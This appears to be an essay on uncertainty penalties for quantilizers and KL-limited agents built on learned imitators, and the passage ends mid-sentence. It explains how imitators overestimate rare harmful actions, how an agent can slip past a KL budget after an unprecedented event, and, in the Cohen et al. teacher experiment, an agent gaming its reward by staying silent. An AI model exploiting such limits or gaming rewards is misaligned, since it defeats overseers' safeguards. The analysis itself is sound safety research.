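# Uncertainty penalties for selecting among a learned imitator's actions

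## What goes wrong when an agent selects among a learned imitator's actions?

Uncertainty penalties are a proposed safeguard for agents that pursue a goal while staying close to what a trusted person or group, called the demonstrator, might do. The demonstrator's probability of taking each possible action is usually unknown, so a machine-learning model, the imitator, estimates it from examples of the demonstrator's behavior. The agent then looks for actions that score well on its goal and whose estimated probability is high enough. A penalty lowers the imitator's estimate for an action when that estimate is uncertain, so that the agent relies less on estimates that may be far too high.

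An imitator can predict the demonstrator well overall and still be very wrong about a few rare actions, and a search for high scores tends to select those actions. The quantilizer is a good example because its safety proof is short and the line where it fails in this case is easy to find.

### The quantilizer and its bound

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that maximize utility, a numerical score for how good an action's results are. Maximizing this score is a concern because it may leave out things that matter. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market but whose score doesn't account for causing a crash.

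A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over the available actions. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws one action at random from what remains. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions to which the base distribution gives nonzero probability. A natural base distribution, and the relevant one here, is the demonstrator's own p(a), the probability that the demonstrator would take action a.

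Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and let h(a) be the harm that a does and that the utility function misses, with h(a) never negative. The safety argument is two lines long:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q, for every action a

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)h(a)

The first line holds because the quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q so that the probabilities sum to one. Each action's probability either drops to zero or is multiplied by 1/q, except that an action straddling the cutoff ends up somewhere in between. Multiplying both sides by the harm and summing over all actions gives the second line. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the demonstrator's.

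This is attractive because h can be anything. Nobody has to list the possible harms, or even foresee them, as long as the demonstrator seldom causes them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the first line and works out what the overall guarantee needs. One condition is that hidden benefits are limited. If actions can be far better than the utility function records as well as far worse, the demonstrator's average may look fine only because large benefits cancel large harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that only plain imitation keeps any guarantee when hidden effects have no limit in either direction. The rest of the argument assumes that this condition holds and that the demonstrator's expected harm is small enough that 100 times as much would be tolerable.

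### Putting the estimate in place of the truth

The proof uses p, and p is what nobody has. An agent in practice draws on p̂(a), the imitator's estimate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on this construction, describes the simplest version: train a generative model on human actions, draw many samples from it for the task at hand, and return the best. Keeping the best of n samples makes no action more than n times as likely as it was, so n plays the part of 1/q. But the guarantee now refers to the model. Rewriting the first line of the proof for the new agent, whose action probabilities are Q̂(a), gives

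Q̂(a) ≤ p̂(a)/q = [p̂(a)/p(a)] · p(a)/q

The factor in brackets is the overestimation ratio, the imitator's probability for the action divided by the demonstrator's. The maximum probability the quantilizer can give each action grows by this factor, so expected harm can reach (1/q) times the sum of p(a)h(a) with each term multiplied by its own ratio. If the imitator overestimates the probability of a harmful action by a factor of 50, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can take that action 5,000 times as often as the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator would never take an action, p(a) is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the harm from that action is no longer bounded.

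Good average accuracy does not help much here, because the bound is supposed to hold for every possible harm function, including one that puts all of the harm on a single action. The forum post *when to use quantilization* makes this point about strategies in general. If a strategy puts far more weight on some action than the base distribution does, it will do badly under a loss function that puts all of the loss on that action. So if the harms are unknown, the multiplier that matters is the largest overestimation ratio among the actions the agent might select, even if the typical ratio is close to one.

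Carey noted that trained quantilizers differ from the theorem's ideal one because they see only samples from the base distribution and rely on a network that approximates the quantilized distribution with errors of its own. Carey built them by ranking human demonstrations, keeping the best, and training a network to copy those. They did better than agents that maximized the flawed score in all three test environments. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Video Pinball, the only environment that met the theorem's condition on hidden harm. The experiment cannot separate the effect of overestimated probabilities from that of other training errors, so it is weak evidence on the present question. It does suggest that we can infer little about a trained quantilizer from a guarantee for the ideal one.

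### Two actions and three imitators

For example, suppose q = 0.01. Action X has utility 10 and harm 1000, and the demonstrator takes it with probability 10⁻⁶. Action G is harmless and has utility 8, and the demonstrator takes it with probability 0.01. The demonstrator's remaining actions, grouped together, are ordinary and harmless, with utility 5.

With the true probabilities, the quantilizer fills its top 1% from the best action down. X comes first but contributes a probability of only 10⁻⁶ toward the 0.01 needed, which is 0.01% of the selection, and G supplies nearly all the rest. Expected harm is 0.0001 × 1000 = 0.1, which is 100 times the demonstrator's 0.001 and exactly the agent's limit. Expected utility rises from about 5 to about 8.

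Now suppose the agent uses imitator 1, which assigns probability 0.01 to X and 0.012 to G. Its estimate for G is slightly too high, which would do no damage. Its estimate for X is 10,000 times too high. Because X has the highest utility and appears to account for 1% of the demonstrator's behavior, it fills the top 1%, and the agent takes X every time. Expected harm is 1000, but measured utility is 10, compared with 8 for the correct quantilizer, so anyone watching the score would see an improvement.

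The usual test of an imitator, log loss, would barely detect the problem. Log loss is the average of −log p̂(a) over actions that the demonstrator took. Imitator 1's log loss exceeds the best achievable by about 0.01 nats (units of log-probability using the natural logarithm). Nearly all of that excess comes from ordinary actions, to which imitator 1 assigns slightly too little probability. X contributes almost nothing, because the demonstrator takes it once in a million decisions and the test set will probably not contain it.

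If the demonstrator had faced the same decision a thousand times and never chosen X, that record alone would count heavily against imitator 1, because an action with probability 0.01 would be absent from a thousand draws only about once in 23,000 tries. But an imitator's job is mostly to generalize to situations that the demonstrator met once or never, where no such record exists.

It also matters why an imitator gives X a probability like 0.01. The demonstrator might really take X one time in a hundred, in which case the number reflects randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. Or the demonstrator's habits here might be unknown, and the imitator's training leaves some possibility that people in this position do X often. This second kind of uncertainty, about the demonstrator's probabilities, is epistemic. More data would reduce it but would not remove the demonstrator's randomness. The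 output is 0.01 in both cases. If a demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation, any spread in the imitator's predictions there is entirely epistemic uncertainty or plain error.

One way to detect the difference is to train several imitators separately on the same task and compare them. The group is called an ensemble, and its disagreement about an action is the spread of the probabilities its members give that action. The hope is that the members agree where the data determine the probability and disagree where they don't. Suppose two more imitators join imitator 1. Each row below shows what a quantilizer would do if it used only that row's probabilities.

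| Probabilities from | X | G | Share of X selected | Share of G selected | Share of ordinary actions selected | Expected harm | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator (true) | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0% | 0.1 | 8.00 |
| Imitator 1 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1000 | 10.00 |
| Imitator 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.010 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 10 | 8.02 |
| Imitator 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.008 | 0.01% | 80% | 19.99% | 0.1 | 7.40 |

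The three imitators' estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 for X and by a factor of 1.5 for G. A penalty could use this contrast, given a rule for combining the estimates. Imitator 3 happens to be right about X but underestimates G, so the agent has to fill the missing fifth of its selection with ordinary actions. Estimates that err on the low side are preferable because this kind of error reduces utility without affecting the harm.

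### Whether imitators make such errors

Small errors can produce a ratio of 10,000 when an action has many steps. When an imitator writes a plan or a message piece by piece, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the pieces, so the overestimation ratios multiply too. An imitator that overestimates the probability of each of 100 steps by 10% overestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about 13,800. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that a language model's distribution can be very close to the true one on average and still, in the worst case, drift far from it in entropy (the spread of its output) as the text gets longer.

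Checking this against real demonstrators is hard because nobody knows their true probabilities. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a language model as the demonstrator instead. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as an artificial language, in which the probability of every sentence can be computed exactly. They then trained fresh models on a million samples of this language and compared the learned probabilities with the true ones on another 500,000 samples. Their measure of error, log p̂ minus log p, is the logarithm of the overestimation ratio.

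The models gave too little probability to sentences drawn from the language, and the shortfall grew as the sentences got rarer. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the log ratio of an imperfect model's probability to the true probability must be negative when averaged over samples from the true distribution. The growth with rarity is more informative. Since a model's probabilities must sum to one, the missing probability had to go elsewhere, and it went to sequences the language would almost never produce rather than to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues showed this by damaging their test sentences step by step, with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, and scoring the resulting 15 million sequences. The models' estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more.

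This pattern is a problem for a quantilizer. The imitators assign too little probability to rare actions that the demonstrator does take, such as G under imitator 3, and too much to actions that the demonstrator would hardly ever take, such as X under imitator 1.

As the training data grew to 30 million sequences, the underestimation shrank and then leveled off. The errors were larger when the target language was more predictable. If this carries over to behavior, an imitator would probably make larger errors when imitating careful people who usually do the same thing. The models are small and old by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues point out that their artificial languages probably have less structure than natural ones, which may have affected the results. They expected their test to be the easier one because the learner and target belonged to the same family of models. The experiment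 shows that the error occurs and in which direction, but not how large it is in current systems.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives a reason to expect that larger models and more data will reduce the problem only slowly, at least for text. The explanation starts from a toy model that only counts the items in its training data. Suppose that the i-th most common item has probability proportional to 1/i^α, a power law, and that training consists of m draws. The model has the least data on items drawn exactly once, and for large m the share of draws that went to such items shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, the value that Cao and colleagues measured for computer code, reducing this share tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data. Ordinary text has α close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the share barely shrinks,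 because new data keep bringing in new items seen only once.

Seeing a rare action once can also produce something like imitator 1. If 10,000 different actions are each as rare as X, together they make up 1% of the demonstrator's behavior, so a batch of 100 demonstrations will contain one of them on average. Raw counting gives that action a probability of 0.01, so the overestimation ratio is 10,000. Real imitators smooth their estimates rather than simply counting, but they have just as little evidence about rare actions.

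Cao and colleagues' measurements on language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit the toy model fairly well. They tested entropy calibration, meaning whether a model's average uncertainty about its own output matches its average log loss on human text. Generated text had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text went on. The mismatch shrank with model size at an exponent of around −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. They calculate that at an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times the data. Newer model families did somewhat better than older ones, perhaps because their training data changed. These results concern an average over whole generations, not the probability of any single action, so the exponents don't directly measure how fast an overestimate like the one for X would shrink. The argument about the tail still applies, because it is about data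 and holds for any imitator that learns from a heavy-tailed record of behavior.

The usual fix for bad text is to cut off the tail, refusing to generate anything below some probability. Cao and colleagues find that lowering the sampling temperature, which shrinks the tail more gently, reduces entropy but increases log loss on human text. A cutoff would work poorly for imitator 1 because it would have to be above 0.01, G's true probability, to remove X.

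Theory on false statements by language models covers the extreme case, where the true probability is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume error-free training data and show that a model fitted to them should still put probability on errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The result requires the model to be roughly calibrated. It doesn't apply to a model that always answers "I don't know", but such a model doesn't match the distribution, which is the purpose of an imitator. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier version of the result, in which the rate of false statements roughly equals the missing mass, the total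 probability of everything absent from the training data. It adds that this bound tells us nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen possibilities.

Evidence from graph generation also suggests that models reproduce the frequencies of rare items poorly, though it concerns rare items that a model omits rather than ones it produces too often. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) compared how often patterns occur in training graphs with how often a model generates them. On MUTAG, a benchmark of small molecules, the rank correlation was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones, and the model never generated some of the rare patterns.

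None of these measurements involved an agent choosing actions for their utility, and choosing that way makes the problem worse. Even before any ranking, actions drawn from an imitator are biased toward those whose probability it overestimates. The log of the overestimation ratio, averaged over the imitator's own draws, is never negative, and it is zero only if the imitator is perfect. Picking the best-scoring draws can add to this bias through an effect related to the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed a mild case in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it for cheerful replies from the student, and limited how far it could stray from a language model's predictions. The limit was 10 nats per conversation, enough to adopt a behavior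 to which the model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The agent used most of that allowance to say nothing, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like that.

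## Does a Bayesian estimate already correct the bias?

To correct estimates that selection has inflated, statisticians combine each one with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule and act on the posterior mean, the average over everything that remains plausible. This removes one kind of bias, but a quantilizer built on a good Bayesian imitator may still need a further penalty. The quantilizer's harm bound depends on the ratio between the agent's action probabilities and the demonstrator's, and the posterior mean can get that ratio badly wrong even with a perfect prior.

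### The optimizer's curse and its remedy

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several alternatives and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero, the highest one tends to be too high, because overestimating an alternative makes it more likely to be picked. In their example, reproduced on the forum reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. For 30 alternatives, the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a shortfall of around two standard deviations. The effect is weaker when the alternatives differ a lot in true value,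 because the best one then usually has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced their numbers for this case after finding a simulation error, but the pattern was the same.

The same applies to an agent that accepts only actions whose estimated probability is above a threshold. An action that people hardly ever take can pass only if the imitator overestimates its probability.

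Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the true values as uncertain too. Call the true values μ and the estimates V. The decision maker assigns a prior distribution to μ, describes how V scatters around μ, uses Bayes' rule to get the distribution of μ given V, and then ranks the alternatives by their posterior means. Let i* be the alternative that comes out on top. The choice depends only on V, so anyone who knows V knows i*, and

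E[μ_i* | V] = the posterior mean of alternative i*

Expected disappointment is therefore zero. The argument works for any selection rule that uses only V, however many alternatives the search covers.

For example, suppose the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. The posterior mean is then half the estimate. The highest of three estimates averages about 1.20. Halving it gives 0.60, which matches the average true value of the chosen alternative.

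The Bayesian remedy already discounts for uncertainty in the sense that it shrinks noisier estimates more. This can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others, whereas halving every estimate would not. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels were distorted by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of these labels was 60. The accurately labeled box was therefore the best choice.

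Whether a Bayesian estimate needs further correction also depends on how the true effects arise, as *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains for experiments on online products. If each true effect is a fresh draw from the prior and the data are then generated from that effect, selection doesn't change the posterior, and no further correction is needed. This fits a company that tests many different changes and keeps the promising ones. If the company instead tests one change repeatedly and looks only at the successful tests, the true effect stays fixed while the data vary, and the estimate does need a correction.

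Mudd and colleagues tested their method on 167 experiments that had paired replications. Shrinking all the estimates by a common rule reduced the mean absolute error from 0.00128 to 0.00112, and adapting the shrinkage to each experiment reduced it to 0.00101. So shrinkage helps when there are many comparable cases to learn a prior from and replications to check the results against. Neither is usually available for an imitator's estimate of a rare action. Even with the right prior, the estimate is unbiased only on average over all the demonstrators the agent might have had, and it can still be far off for the actual one.

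### Why an unbiased probability does not bound the harm

The three imitators from the earlier example can be treated as three hypotheses about the demonstrator, each with a weight of one third. They give the harmful action X probabilities of 0.01, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, so the posterior mean is 0.003367. If the weights are exactly right, then in a third of the situations that look like this one, people do X one time in a hundred. In that case 0.003367 is unbiased in Smith and Winkler's sense, and it stays unbiased if the agent picks X out of a million candidates.

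An agent that takes action a with probability Q(a) takes it Q(a)/p(a) times as often as the demonstrator, and the quantilizer's guarantee requires this multiplier to be at most 1/q. The uncertain part is 1/p(a). If the agent took X every time, the multiplier calculated from the posterior mean would be 1/0.003367, or 297. But the multiplier is 100 if imitator 1 is right, 10,000 if imitator 2 is right and 1,000,000 if imitator 3 is right, for an average of 336,700.

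The difference comes from Jensen's inequality. Because 1/p is convex, the average of 1/p is larger than 1 divided by the average of p whenever p is uncertain. Multiplying the posterior mean by the average of 1/p gives its expected overestimation ratio, which is 1,134 here. So an estimate whose difference from the true value averages zero can still have a ratio to the true value that averages more than a thousand.

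Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses the posterior mean. The mean for G, the harmless and useful action, is 0.01, which happens to be correct. X fills 33.67% of the selection and G fills the rest. If the demonstrator's true probability for X is 10⁻⁶, as in the original example, expected harm is 337, compared with a limit of 0.1. This is better than using imitator 1 alone (1000) but much worse than using imitator 2 or 3. Averaging doesn't reduce a large overestimate by much, because the mean of N probabilities is at least 1/N of the largest.

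There is a case in which the posterior mean is enough. Write p_i(a) for the probability under hypothesis i and p̄(a) for the posterior mean, and suppose that the harm h(a) is the same whichever hypothesis is true. A quantilizer that uses p̄ then satisfies

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p̄(a)h(a) = (1/q) · [the average over i of Σ p_i(a)h(a)]

The expression in brackets is the expected harm from the demonstrator, given the uncertainty about the demonstrator's habits. The agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times that. With the harm of X fixed at 1000, the expected harm from the demonstrator is 3.367, and the agent's is 100 times as much, consistent with the bound. This would be a reasonable guarantee for dangers unrelated to people's habits, such as an unnoticed crack in a bridge.

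Often, though, people avoid an action because it is harmful. A hypothesis under which people almost never do X is then also one under which X is probably bad, so p_i and h vary together and the middle step of the calculation fails. Suppose we trust the demonstrator to keep the expected harm from X at 0.1 under every hypothesis. Then X does harm of 0.1 if imitator 1 is right, 10 if imitator 2 is right and 1000 if imitator 3 is right, an average of 336.7. The agent takes X 33.67% of the time in all three cases, so its expected harm is 113. This is 1,134 times the demonstrator's, the same factor as the expected overestimation ratio.

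Quantilizers are meant for this second case, since the reason to imitate a trusted person is that their habits carry information about dangers nobody wrote down. To keep the guarantee here, the agent could replace the posterior mean with the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/p. For X this is 2.97 × 10⁻⁶, close to the lowest of the three estimates. If any hypothesis with positive weight assigns an action zero probability, the harmonic mean is also zero. So even without extra caution, the agent has to use a probability close to the lowest plausible one to keep the guarantee on average.

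*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared ways to correct the results of the winning treatment in a business experiment, and found that the best method depends on the purpose. The uncorrected averages did well for choosing which treatment to deploy, even though they can overstate how well the winner will do. A Bayesian agent also doesn't have to use the posterior mean. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a posterior to search for hypotheses that are cautious but still plausible, and bounds the probability of harm with those.

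### How little a Bayesian imitator can rule out

Three made-up hypotheses leave open whether a serious Bayesian imitator would keep giving weight to something like imitator 1. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would. Their analysis uses the safeguard most common in language-model training, a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent and the imitator. For an agent π and an imitator β,

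KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/β(a)]

This is the average log ratio between their probabilities, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. A quantilizer obeys such a limit automatically. Its probability ratios never exceed 1/q, so its divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01.

The order of the two arguments matters. Training makes KL(τ‖β) small, where τ is the demonstrator, and the safeguard makes KL(π‖β) small, but we care about KL(π‖τ), the agent's divergence from the demonstrator. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the first two can be small while the third is large. In Cohen and colleagues' counterexample, the imitator and the agent both take some action with the same small probability, say 1%, and the demonstrator never takes it. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the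 demonstrator's is about 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. Imitator 1 is a less extreme example, in which an agent that always does X is 4.6 nats from the imitator and 13.8 nats from the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that output probabilities. A program of length L bits gets a prior weight of 2^−L, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The imitator, written ξ, observes trusted people acting for a while and then predicts with the posterior mean, which is the average of all the programs' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. The hypotheses include every demonstrator whose behavior a program can describe, so the result can't be attributed to an overly narrow class of models.

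Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the agent's first chance to send a certain kind of email. Let U be the agent's utility function and v any value short of the best achievable. Theorem 1 states that when E occurs, there is a policy that achieves more than v and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history))

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The last term covers a number that determines when the search stops. Δ denotes the whole sum.

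The proof builds a double for every program among the hypotheses. The double copies the original until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it. Writing the double takes at most Δ additional bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two make identical predictions before E, so data from that period cannot favor either. When E happens, the doubles together still hold at least 2^−Δ of the posterior weight, so the imitator gives the high-scoring policy at least that much probability. The agent can copy the imitator until E and then switch. It incurs the penalty for switching only once, however long it then follows the new policy.

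The theorem holds whatever the trusted people did, even if they would never behave like this. The imitator's estimate isn't a mistake given its data, which don't exclude a demonstrator who changes after E. The proof also covers quantilizers, because it shows that the agent's probability for any sequence of actions is at most 2^Δ times the imitator's. A quantilizer over whole sequences could therefore adopt the policy if q were 2^−Δ or smaller.

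How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ, which Cohen and colleagues don't calculate. Even a compact search procedure might take hundreds or thousands of bits. One decision at q = 0.01 allows only 6.6 bits, so the theorem doesn't undermine a single cautious choice. But a thousand such decisions allow a total of about 6,600 bits, though no more than 6.6 at any one step. The result therefore mostly threatens agents that act for a long time under a limit that grows with the number of actions. The threat also depends on high scores being dangerous and on the agent being capable enough to find the policy that the theorem proves exists.

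The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound, so more demonstrations, the usual remedy for an uncertain imitator, help only indirectly. Once the data include the simple events, the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe, and K(E) grows. Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step that is simple to describe. That step may be extremely far away, however, and the proposition puts no limit on the wait. Cohen and colleagues make the point more persuasively with a practical comparison to self-driving cars, whose developers have huge datasets and still keep meeting road conditions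 that the data don't contain.

The three imitators show a milder form of the same problem. The earlier record of 1,000 identical decisions without X cuts imitator 1's weight from one third to about 1 in 44,000. But imitator 2 gives X a probability of only 10⁻⁴, so most runs of that length would contain no X if it were correct, and it keeps 48% of the weight. The posterior mean is 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, still 48 times the true value. Reducing it to about twice the true value would take roughly 46,000 observations of the same decision.

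A different measure of distance would not solve this. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance is worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under that limit, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its flawed utility function, even if the imitator is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out anything the imitator gives zero probability.

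### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a real language model in their experiment with the teacher and student. Mixtral-8x7B, which is well behind today's best models, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. A separate model determined the teacher's reward by scoring the cheerfulness of each student reply from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

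The usual method subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of divergence. Cohen and colleagues found that once the agent discovered a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole conversation, and they raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

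The agents drifted toward empty replies. When the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. The agents used a large part of their budget on the first few silences. After that, the imitator itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. This is the one-time use of budget in the theorem's proof. With 20 nats, the teacher could also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for still more turns. Ten nats were not enough to make that switch or to make silence certain.

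Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First transcript judged better | First transcript judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the untrained imitator | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the untrained imitator | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% margins are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the larger budget clearly made the teacher worse. Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even with this tighter limit, the 10-nat agents sent empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often. A per-token limit is therefore a poor guide to how strange a long conversation can become.

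The experiment doesn't test the whole theory. Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence is simple, but not because it is optimal for this reward. They also describe both the language model and the training as too weak to validate the theorem directly. Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian, although its training minimizes the same kind of prediction error.

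There is also no measurement of how often real teachers fall silent. The claim that the imitator overestimates silence rests on Cohen and colleagues' plausible guess about real conversations, so the overestimation ratio is unknown.

A perfect imitator would also have allowed some bad behavior at 10 nats, since the reward was flawed and the budget was large. A more precise test would train one model to imitate another, as LeBrun and colleagues did with sentences, so that the agent's divergence from both the demonstrator and the imitator could be calculated.

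In a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The reader suggested checking the divergence at several scales, for instance on a summary of the conversation as well as token by token, but noted that this would need testing. A summary such as "the teacher never answers" might look improbable even where each further silence looks normal. The paper's 2025 published version keeps the original conclusion that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

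### Whether the right prior would settle it

The same disagreement came up earlier over agents that are uncertain about what people want. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that an agent could escape Goodhart's law by properly accounting for all its uncertainty. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes for it, and the optimizer's curse is one form of it. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a forum post from June 2019, replied that a weighted average of several imperfect utility functions is just another imperfect utility function. The average may withstand more optimization than its components do, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to withstand unlimited optimization. The same objection applies to an average of imperfect imitators.

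The post's main objection is that posterior means are proven not to disappoint only if the prior is objectively correct. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the same point about Smith and Winkler's guarantee, which fails if the assumed prior differs from the true one. People often make a weaker assumption instead, realizability, which requires only that the truth be among the hypotheses. Without it, Bayesian updating isn't guaranteed to converge or to correct a bias that keeps showing up in the data. A learner could be designed to notice and adjust for such biases, but the post points out that this would not protect against extreme cases that the learner has rarely seen.

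The estimate is especially sensitive to the prior when actions are rare. Suppose the right weight for imitator 1 is one in ten thousand. A prior that gives it one in a hundred also treats it as unlikely, but imitator 1 then adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimate for X instead of 10⁻⁶. For common quantities, a hierarchical model can learn the prior from the spread of many similar cases. Smith and Winkler used such a model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) follows an earlier paper on decision trees by the same statistician, which also used one. But learning how often people do one-in-a-million things takes millions of comparable decisions.

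In a reply, a defender of Armstrong's side agreed that realizability is necessary and proposed to ensure it by making the set of possible utility functions very large. For imitators, Theorem 1 is a problem for this approach. A narrow set of hypotheses may leave out the real demonstrator, while a very broad one includes demonstrators who would do almost anything after an unprecedented event.

The *AISC team report*, a follow-up from 2023, accepts that an ideal belief distribution would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allows, but considers it out of reach because the prior is hard to specify and computationally intractable to update. This seems the fairest version of the claim that the prior is the whole difficulty. With correct joint beliefs about people's habits and the harms of their actions, an agent could calculate expected harm directly and wouldn't need a quantilizer.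 A correct prior over habits alone is not enough, as the 1/p calculation shows.

Another reply in the 2019 thread argued that people's actual preferences needn't be among the models, as long as at least one model rules out each plan those preferences would rule out. The post's author answered that when the models are averaged, the others can outweigh one that rates a plan very low. Imitator 3 is outweighed in this way, since it has the right probability for X but hardly affects the mean. The reply's argument needs a rule under which one low estimate is enough to stop an action. Cohen and colleagues propose such a rule for imitators, which takes the lowest probability among the hypotheses that remain plausible.

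## How is a penalty computed and applied to candidates?

Taking the lowest estimate is one of several ways to combine an ensemble's estimates into a pessimistic probability ℓ(a), which is intended to be no higher than the demonstrator's true p(a). Most of these rules come from related problems, such as planning a car's route or recognizing unfamiliar images, where they also discount whatever separately trained models disagree about. For a quantilizer, the important differences are how many imitators can be wrong about an action before the rule allows it, and what the agent then does with ℓ(a).

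### Rules for a low estimate

Write p̄(a) for the mean of the ensemble's estimates for action a, and s(a) for their standard deviation. The most familiar rule is a lower confidence bound:

ℓ(a) = max(0, p̄(a) − k · s(a))

The number k sets how cautious the rule is, and the maximum keeps the result from going negative. The rule assumes that the true value rarely lies more than k standard deviations below the mean. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts the same margin from estimates of an action's future reward.

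For a rare action, choosing k amounts to assuming how many ensemble members are wrong. Suppose that a fraction f of the members give the action the same inflated probability and the others give it practically zero. The mean is then f times the inflated value and the standard deviation is √(f(1−f)) times it, so the bound (the mean minus k standard deviations) reaches zero once k is at least √(f/(1−f)). The rule therefore removes the action if at most 50% of the members inflate it when k = 1, or at most 80% when k = 2.

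*Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) showed that the penalty can turn into a bonus for uncertain actions when all members of a value-estimating ensemble train toward the same pessimistic targets.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes subtracting either the standard deviation or the variance from a reward, and considers the variance particularly effective against responses with high uncertainty. Subtracting the variance has almost no effect on raw probabilities, however, because their standard deviations are far below 1 and squaring makes them even smaller. The three imitators' estimates for the harmful action X have a standard deviation of 0.0047 but a variance of only 0.000022, so subtracting the variance barely lowers the mean of 0.003367.

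The variance becomes useful on a logarithmic scale, as in the WAIC score (the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion):

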